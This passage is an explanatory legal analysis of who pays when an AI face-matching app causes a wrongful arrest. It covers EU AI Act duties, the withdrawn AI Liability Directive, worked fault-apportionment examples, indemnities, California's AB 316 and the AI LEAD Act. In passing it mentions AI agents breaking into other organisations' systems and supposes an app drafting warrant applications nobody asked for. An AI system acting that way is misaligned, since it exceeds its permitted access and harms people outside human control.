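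Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match. Osorio could have relied on a rule like this if, as he alleges, the detective had no other evidence. It would have helped Robert Williams less, because police had also shown his photograph to a witness, even though her identification was worthless. Detroit's settlement is stricter on this point because it also forbids an arrest based on a match plus a lineup.

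Police who search recorded footage for a suspect they have already identified generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. An initial search to identify a possible suspect is exempt if it is based on objective facts linked to the offence. Most of the American arrests began with this kind of initial search.

#### When a customer becomes the provider

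A company or police force takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a force that adopted an ordinary chatbot to match suspects could become the provider, and would then have to test the system and document its accuracy. It is less clear whether this would apply if one officer tried the chatbot once.

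The chatbot's original developer must then cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that bans police face matching therefore need not help a force that uses the chatbot for it, which is reasonable if the force knew of the ban.

Model developers must also give integrators, the companies that build on their models, enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. The documentation must include the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the types of input and information about the training data. It does not have to include error rates for comparing faces, so an integrator could receive all the required documentation and still have to measure those rates itself. Developers of open-source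 models are exempt from this duty unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider disclosure by providers a poor answer when many organisations contribute to a harm. *Regulating AI Agents* is about systems that act with little human supervision, but relying on disclosure has a similar weakness in the case of the police app. The developer can describe its model accurately and the integrator can pass the description on without either of them testing the model on security footage.

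#### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk face identification were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Under the 2024 text, high-risk systems already in use by public authorities had until August 2030 to comply, so the new duties may not apply to some police software until later.

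The Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, include one on indiscriminately collecting face pictures from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. The Act also lets police use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, and they may not base a harmful decision solely on it. The equivalent rule for decisions from searches of recorded footage does not apply until December 2027.

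Model developers have had to provide their documentation since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

The delay weakens the man's case against the app's suppliers. If the app broke the high-risk rules in 2028, a court could presume it was defective, and missing logs would be among the easiest breaches to prove. He cannot use those rules for an arrest in 2027 and will probably have to rely on the presumption for technically difficult cases.

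### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims outside product liability. It announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

The 2022 proposal would have applied to claims based on fault, for any harm that national law recognises. That could have included lost liberty and reputation. It would have added two things:

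- **Disclosure before a lawsuit.** A person who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed him could have asked its provider or user for evidence, and then asked a court to order its release. He could have made this request to the police as well as the software company. A refusal to obey the order would have created a presumption that the defendant had breached its duty of care.
- **A presumed causal link.** If he proved a relevant fault, showed that it had probably influenced the AI's output and proved that the output led to his harm, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. For providers of high-risk systems, the relevant faults were breaches of certain AI Act requirements.

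Both would in principle have helped a claimant in Osorio's position. But the proposal's introductory text excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a person in the ordinary way. A detective who obtains a warrant after a face match closely fits this exclusion, so companies would have argued that the new rules did not apply. A claimant could have replied that an officer who approves a match without checking it has made no real assessment, but he would first have had to argue that the rules covered him at all.

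Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose maker has to pay. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI. The debate followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which may harm a business without harming any person.

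The centre-right Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari opposes new rules because the AI Act is already a full rulebook, and parts of it have yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. The Commission withdrew the proposal as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. There is a sensible case for waiting, since software companies are about to face product liability without fault across the EU, and another set of liability rules might add legal costs before anyone knows what the first set fails to cover.

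Kokalari's argument is weaker on compensation, because AI Act fines go to the authorities, not to the injured person. Van Sparrentak's comparison also has a weakness, because the product liability directive already covers a charger that burns someone and will cover software that makes someone ill, but does not cover a healthy person who has lost four months of freedom. Reviving the 2022 text would close this gap only if lawmakers also removed the exclusion for human decisions that rely on AI advice.

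## Dividing one loss between a developer and a deployer: a worked example

No court appears to have divided the loss from a false face match between the police and the software companies, so this example uses assumed figures. In the earlier police app example, an integrator built the app on a foundation model, the app picked the wrong man for a burglary, and he spent four months in jail. Suppose his loss is $1,000,000 and a jury finds the police 60% at fault, the integrator 15% and the model's developer 25%. The detective and the city count as one defendant for now.

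### What each would owe

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the man can collect the whole sum from any defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share can seek the excess from the others through a claim called contribution.

Missouri combines joint and several liability with proportionate liability. Under section 537.067 of its statutes, reproduced in FindLaw's *Joint and several liability of defendants in tort actions*, a defendant who bears 51% or more of the fault is jointly and severally liable for the whole judgment. A defendant below 51% owes only their own percentage, except in some railway cases and where the defendant is an employer, who is also liable for an employee's share.

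| Rule | Most the man can collect from the police | From the integrator | From the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $600,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Missouri | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |

If everyone can pay, the outcome is the same under all three rules. The man receives $1,000,000, and after contribution the police have paid $600,000, the integrator $150,000 and the developer $250,000. The outcomes differ if, for example, the integrator is bankrupt. Under several liability, the man loses $150,000. Under Missouri's rule, he can collect that sum from the police, and under full joint and several liability, he can collect it from the police or the developer.

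Missouri's statute forbids the parties to tell jurors what its threshold does. A jury that lowers the police's share of fault from 51% to 50% may therefore think it has made a trivial adjustment, when it has halved the most the man can collect from the police, from $1,000,000 to $500,000.

### If the police owe nothing

Suppose now that the detective has qualified immunity and that no policy or training failure makes the city liable. The result depends on whether the jury may still assign the police a share of the fault.

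Under the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, liability is several only, and jurors must consider everyone who contributed to the injury, including people the claimant could not have sued. Missouri jurors probably would not count those people. vLex's *Section 4 Current State of the Law of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), a practice book for the state's lawyers, describes jurors dividing fault among the parties at the trial. If they kept the two companies in the same proportion, 15 to 25, the integrator would bear 37.5% and the developer 62.5%.

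| Rule, with the police not liable | Integrator owes | Developer owes | The man recovers | He recovers if the integrator is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, police counted (Michigan) | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Several, police not counted | $375,000 | $625,000 | $1,000,000 | $625,000 |
| Joint and several | Up to $1,000,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
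| Missouri, police not counted | $375,000 | Up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The developer's exposure in Missouri has risen from $250,000 to the entire loss, though its conduct has not changed. Even if its share of fault were only 16% against the integrator's 15%, it would hold 52% of the remaining fault and owe the entire loss.

In practice the developer would spend the trial blaming the detective, who would not be a defendant. Jurors who cannot assign the police a percentage of fault can still decide that the police were the sole cause, in which case the man recovers nothing from anyone. Under Missouri law he would therefore recover either his full damages or nothing, while under Michigan law he would have a better chance of recovering a partial award of $400,000.

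Michigan's rule is uncertain in two respects. It covers personal injury, property damage and wrongful death, so a court would first have to accept that a wrongful arrest is a personal injury. The state's Supreme Court also held, in *David Romain v Frankenmuth Mutual Insurance* (2009, Justia), that a party can be assigned a share of the fault only if it owed the claimant a legal duty. To use that ruling, the man would have to argue, oddly, that the police owed him no duty.

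Some Missouri legislators want the state's law to be closer to Michigan's. The Missouri Senate's *SB 826* would abolish joint liability, and its *SB 1565* would do so for product claims and let jurors assign fault to people who are not part of the lawsuit. Either bill could reduce the man's recovery from $1,000,000 to $400,000. Counsel Stack's *Joint and several liability of defendants in tort actions* (2026) lists no amendment to section 537.067 since 2005.

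A settlement produces a similar gap. Suppose the police pay the man $300,000 before trial, the sum that Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks each received. In Michigan the jury still counts the police's 60% share, so he collects $400,000 from the companies and ends with $700,000. In Missouri the court subtracts the $300,000 from the total, and he can pursue the companies for the remaining $700,000.

Even when defendants are liable for the whole sum, a plaintiff can collect only what they can be made to pay. In a Missouri car crash case that began before the 2005 amendment, a jury awarded a couple $19 million against Kansas City and a driver who was 1% at fault. Sovereign immunity capped the city's payment at $300,000 and a contract limited the driver's to $50,000, so the couple could collect less than 2% of their award. The Missouri Court of Appeals (2003) made the driver pay his $50,000 although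 he had no right to contribution from the city.

### Where the percentages come from

Michigan law requires jurors to weigh both the nature of each person's conduct and how closely it is causally connected to the damage. There is no formula for combining them. Causation alone cannot determine the shares, because the man would have stayed at home if any one of the three had acted differently. The shares therefore depend mostly on the first consideration, roughly how badly each one behaved.

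A few documents could substantially change the 60, 15 and 25 split. An email showing that the integrator's engineers rejected a "none of these" answer because police customers liked getting a name would raise the integrator's share. A log showing that the detective ignored an alibi would raise the police's share. The developer's share would probably fall to zero if the model had returned low scores and the integrator had hidden them.

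Jurors tend to choose simple numbers. In *Marylou Hein, et al. v. Oriental Gardens, Inc., et al* (Ott Law), a Missouri case about a fall, jurors put one third of the fault on the injured woman and two thirds on a company, which reduced damages of $60,747 to a judgment for $40,498. Nobody could say why the split was not 30% and 70%. Appeal courts rarely change such a choice, so a developer cannot predict its share with much confidence even when it knows all the facts.

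### Constitutional and product claims in one trial

The example has so far treated the police as an ordinary careless defendant, but the man would probably sue them under Section 1983 and the companies under state product law. One jury can hear both claims, but a single apportionment would not cover both.

When several people violate the Constitution and together cause a single, indivisible injury, federal courts generally hold each of them liable for all of it. In *Watts v. Laurent* (1985), a federal appeals court applied that rule to officials who had failed to protect a young inmate, although the jury had tried to divide the award between them. State laws that limit a defendant's liability to its percentage of fault do not ordinarily reduce a Section 1983 award.

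A judge could therefore ask the jury for one total and then for percentages that apply only to the state claims. The detective would owe $1,000,000 on the federal claim. If the state's rule is several liability, the companies would owe $150,000 and $250,000 on the product claims. The man could collect from any combination of them, up to $1,000,000 in total.

A detective who has paid the whole loss may be unable to recover the companies' $400,000, because it is unsettled whether Section 1983 gives defendants a right to contribution. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to create such a right under two federal discrimination statutes, and lower courts have disagreed about Section 1983. In practice, the city would usually bear the loss instead of the detective. *Police Indemnification* (2014), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, found that governments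 had paid 99.98% of the money that claimants recovered in civil rights cases against officers at 81 American law enforcement agencies.

Comparing the fault in a constitutional violation with the fault in a design mistake is also awkward. Michigan jurors can do it because the state's definition of fault expressly includes intentional conduct, but courts in some other states refuse to weigh a deliberate wrong against carelessness. In those states, proof that the detective lied to a magistrate might remove the police from the comparison and leave the companies to share liability for the entire state claim. The developer would still argue that the lie was a superseding cause.

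### The same loss under European rules

The European directive covers only part of the $1 million loss. Suppose that $200,000 is pay lost while in custody, $100,000 is for therapy and lost pay due to an illness that a doctor diagnosed afterwards, $150,000 is for the suffering the illness caused, and $550,000 is for lost liberty and reputation. Only the $250,000 that results from the illness is clearly covered.

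For that part, the man is better off than in Michigan. Either company owes him the full $250,000 if its product or component was defective, and the fault of the police does not reduce that amount. Under Michigan's rule, the two companies would together owe 40% of it, or $100,000. If the companies then split the full $250,000 in a ratio of 15 to 25, the integrator bears $93,750 and the developer $156,250.

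If national law gave him nothing for the other $750,000, he would have $250,000 in Europe against $400,000 in Michigan.

### What the contracts do afterwards

The contracts between the companies do not bind the man, but they can change who bears the cost after he has been paid. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. A liability cap limits what one party to the contract can recover from the other.

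OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 required customers to cover third parties' claims about the applications they built on its models, and capped OpenAI's liability to each customer at what that customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI promised to cover customers only against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, so that promise would not help a company sued over an arrest. Amazon Web Services has also long capped its liability at twelve months' fees in its standard customer agreement.

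Suppose the integrator accepted terms like these and pays the developer $40,000 a year. Under several liability, the developer pays the man its $250,000 share and recovers it from the integrator under the indemnity. The integrator's total rises from $150,000 to $400,000, plus the developer's legal costs. If the police are not liable and the man collects the whole $1,000,000 from the integrator under joint and several liability, the integrator can seek the developer's 62.5% share, or $625,000. It gets at most $40,000 if the cap applies and nothing if the indemnity applies.

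The integrator can reply that many American courts will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract is very clear about it, and that some refuse to enforce a cap on liability for gross negligence. The developer's more practical worry is that the integrator may be a small company with few assets. If the integrator goes bankrupt, its indemnity is worth very little, and the man can still collect from the developer.

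In Europe, a contract between the companies can also decide how they finally divide the loss. The directive lets a small or very small software maker get its customer's written agreement not to claim back what the customer has paid out for a defect in the software. A start-up that trains a face-matching model could use this rule, but a large developer could not.

The integrator will want its contract with the police force to protect it from liability. Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed responsibility for misidentification, and a city may accept a similar clause even where it lacks the power to give an indemnity. If the city then pays the whole judgment, the clause can stop it from recovering the integrator's $150,000 share, leaving the public to pay for the integrator's mistake.

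### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

Lawyers who use economics approach the problem differently. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, because that party will then take the precautions worth taking. Percentages of blame matter much less on this view.

Suppose that the app leads to four such arrests a year across all its police customers, each causing a loss of $1,000,000. The integrator could halve the number by adding a "none of these" answer, for $100,000 a year. The police forces could prevent three quarters of the arrests by demanding independent evidence every time, which would cost them $500,000 a year in detectives' hours. The integrator can prevent arrests more cheaply, at $50,000 for each arrest avoided, compared with about $167,000 for the police. If only the integrator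 is liable, it adds the answer, and two arrests a year remain.

Extra checks by the police would prevent 1.5 of those two, saving $1,500,000 at a cost of $500,000, but police who owe nothing have no financial reason to make the checks. Precautions by several parties often add to each other, so holding only the cheapest preventer liable can leave the second-best precaution unused. The theory also requires a court to know who the cheapest preventer is, which is hard when each party knows only its own part of the system.

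Splitting the loss gives each company a reason to act, but that reason can be too weak. Suppose the integrator's new answer costs $400,000 a year instead, and the integrator is strictly liable for 15% of every loss. Adding the answer would cut its yearly bill from $600,000 to $300,000. That saving is less than the $400,000 cost, so the integrator doesn't add the answer, even though doing so would prevent $2,000,000 of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, an integrator that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so adding the answer saves the full $600,000 and is worth the cost. This is an advantage of negligence over strict liability where several companies share a loss, though it depends on a jury being able to tell what reasonable care was.

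If bargaining were easy, the developer and deployer would agree by contract to put the loss on whoever could prevent it, however the courts would divide it. But standard terms reflect bargaining power, and a developer with thousands of customers pushes the loss onto them whether or not they can do anything about the model.

Hilbert proposes borrowing from other industries in which many parties contribute to one harm. One of his models is American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor owes its share and must prove any claim that the share is smaller. He also mentions a tax on every vaccine dose, which pays for injuries, and the pooled insurance that nuclear operators must buy. A pool funded by suppliers of police software would pay the man even if the detective were immune. But a careless supplier would pay the same as a careful one unless contributions depended on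 each supplier's record.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The legislature passed this rule as AB 316. The Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The statute's prohibition changes almost nothing in this example. The developer would blame the detective and the integrator, and the statute expressly still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

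California's older rule on dividing damages matters more to the man than AB 316. Under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic loss but owe only their own percentage of noneconomic loss. If the police are immune and a court counts their fault, he can recover $580,000 from the companies, with or without AB 316. That is all $300,000 of his lost pay and therapy costs, plus 40% of the other $700,000.

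AB 316 would matter more if the app worked with less supervision, for instance by running searches overnight and drafting warrant applications that nobody had asked for. The app's maker might then argue that no human chose this man and that the software's decision broke the chain of causation. The law bars the developer, the integrator and the police from making that argument. But the maker may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do, and the two arguments could sound much the same to a jury.

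The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), acknowledges that no court had yet tested the defence that the bill abolished. The trade group TechNet objected that the bill risked strict liability and would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final wording largely addresses that objection, since defendants can still make those arguments.

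### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would go much further. The bill would classify AI systems as products by statute and create a federal product liability claim for them. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be liable, without proof of carelessness, for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous.

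The bill would be better for a wrongly arrested man than the European directive. It counts financial and reputational injury and emotional distress as harm, which covers most of the million, though it does not mention lost liberty. He would have four years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would also apply to arrests made before it became law.

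He would still need to prove that the defect was a proximate cause of the harm, so the detective's decision would remain the companies' main defence. For a design claim, he would normally also have to show a reasonable alternative design, and the "none of these" answer is a good candidate.

The bill is much more lenient toward deployers, who are liable only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. A use that the developer intended is not misuse. The integrator designed the app, so it would probably count as a developer. A police force that used the app as intended would not be liable, and if a solvent developer was in the case, the judge would have to dismiss the force from the claim on request. These protections apply only to claims under the bill, so the man could still sue the police under Section 1983.

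If the developer is bankrupt or out of the court's reach, a deployer can be liable in its place, to the same extent. A city is a "person" under the bill, so this could apply to its police force. If the force ran a downloaded foreign model on its own computers and could not bring the developer to court, it could owe the developer's $250,000 as well as anything it owed under Section 1983. It could seek repayment from the developer but might not be able to collect.

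The bill's rule for shared fault is badly drafted. If a developer and a deployer both contributed, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but joint liability normally means owing more than one's own portion. A developer responsible for 25% of the loss could be read as owing $250,000, or as owing the whole loss if a court decided that the harm could not be divided. The bill has no rule for sharing a loss between two developers, and the integrator and the model's maker would probably both be developers.

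It would also strike out some of the contract terms described above. A developer could not unreasonably limit its liability in a contract with a deployer, so a cap at twelve months' fees might be unenforceable. It is less clear whether this rule would cover an indemnity, which moves liability to someone else without limiting it.

The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists three cosponsors, the last two of whom joined in March 2026, and no recorded votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is leaving the Senate.

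In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released another federal proposal, a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Wu (2026) first reported it in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Earlier that year, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, worked on a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described in September a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state AI laws. If either of the drafts that override state AI laws passed, California would have to argue that AB 316 is a rule about lawsuits and not an AI law, which would be difficult because the statute opens by defining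 artificial intelligence.
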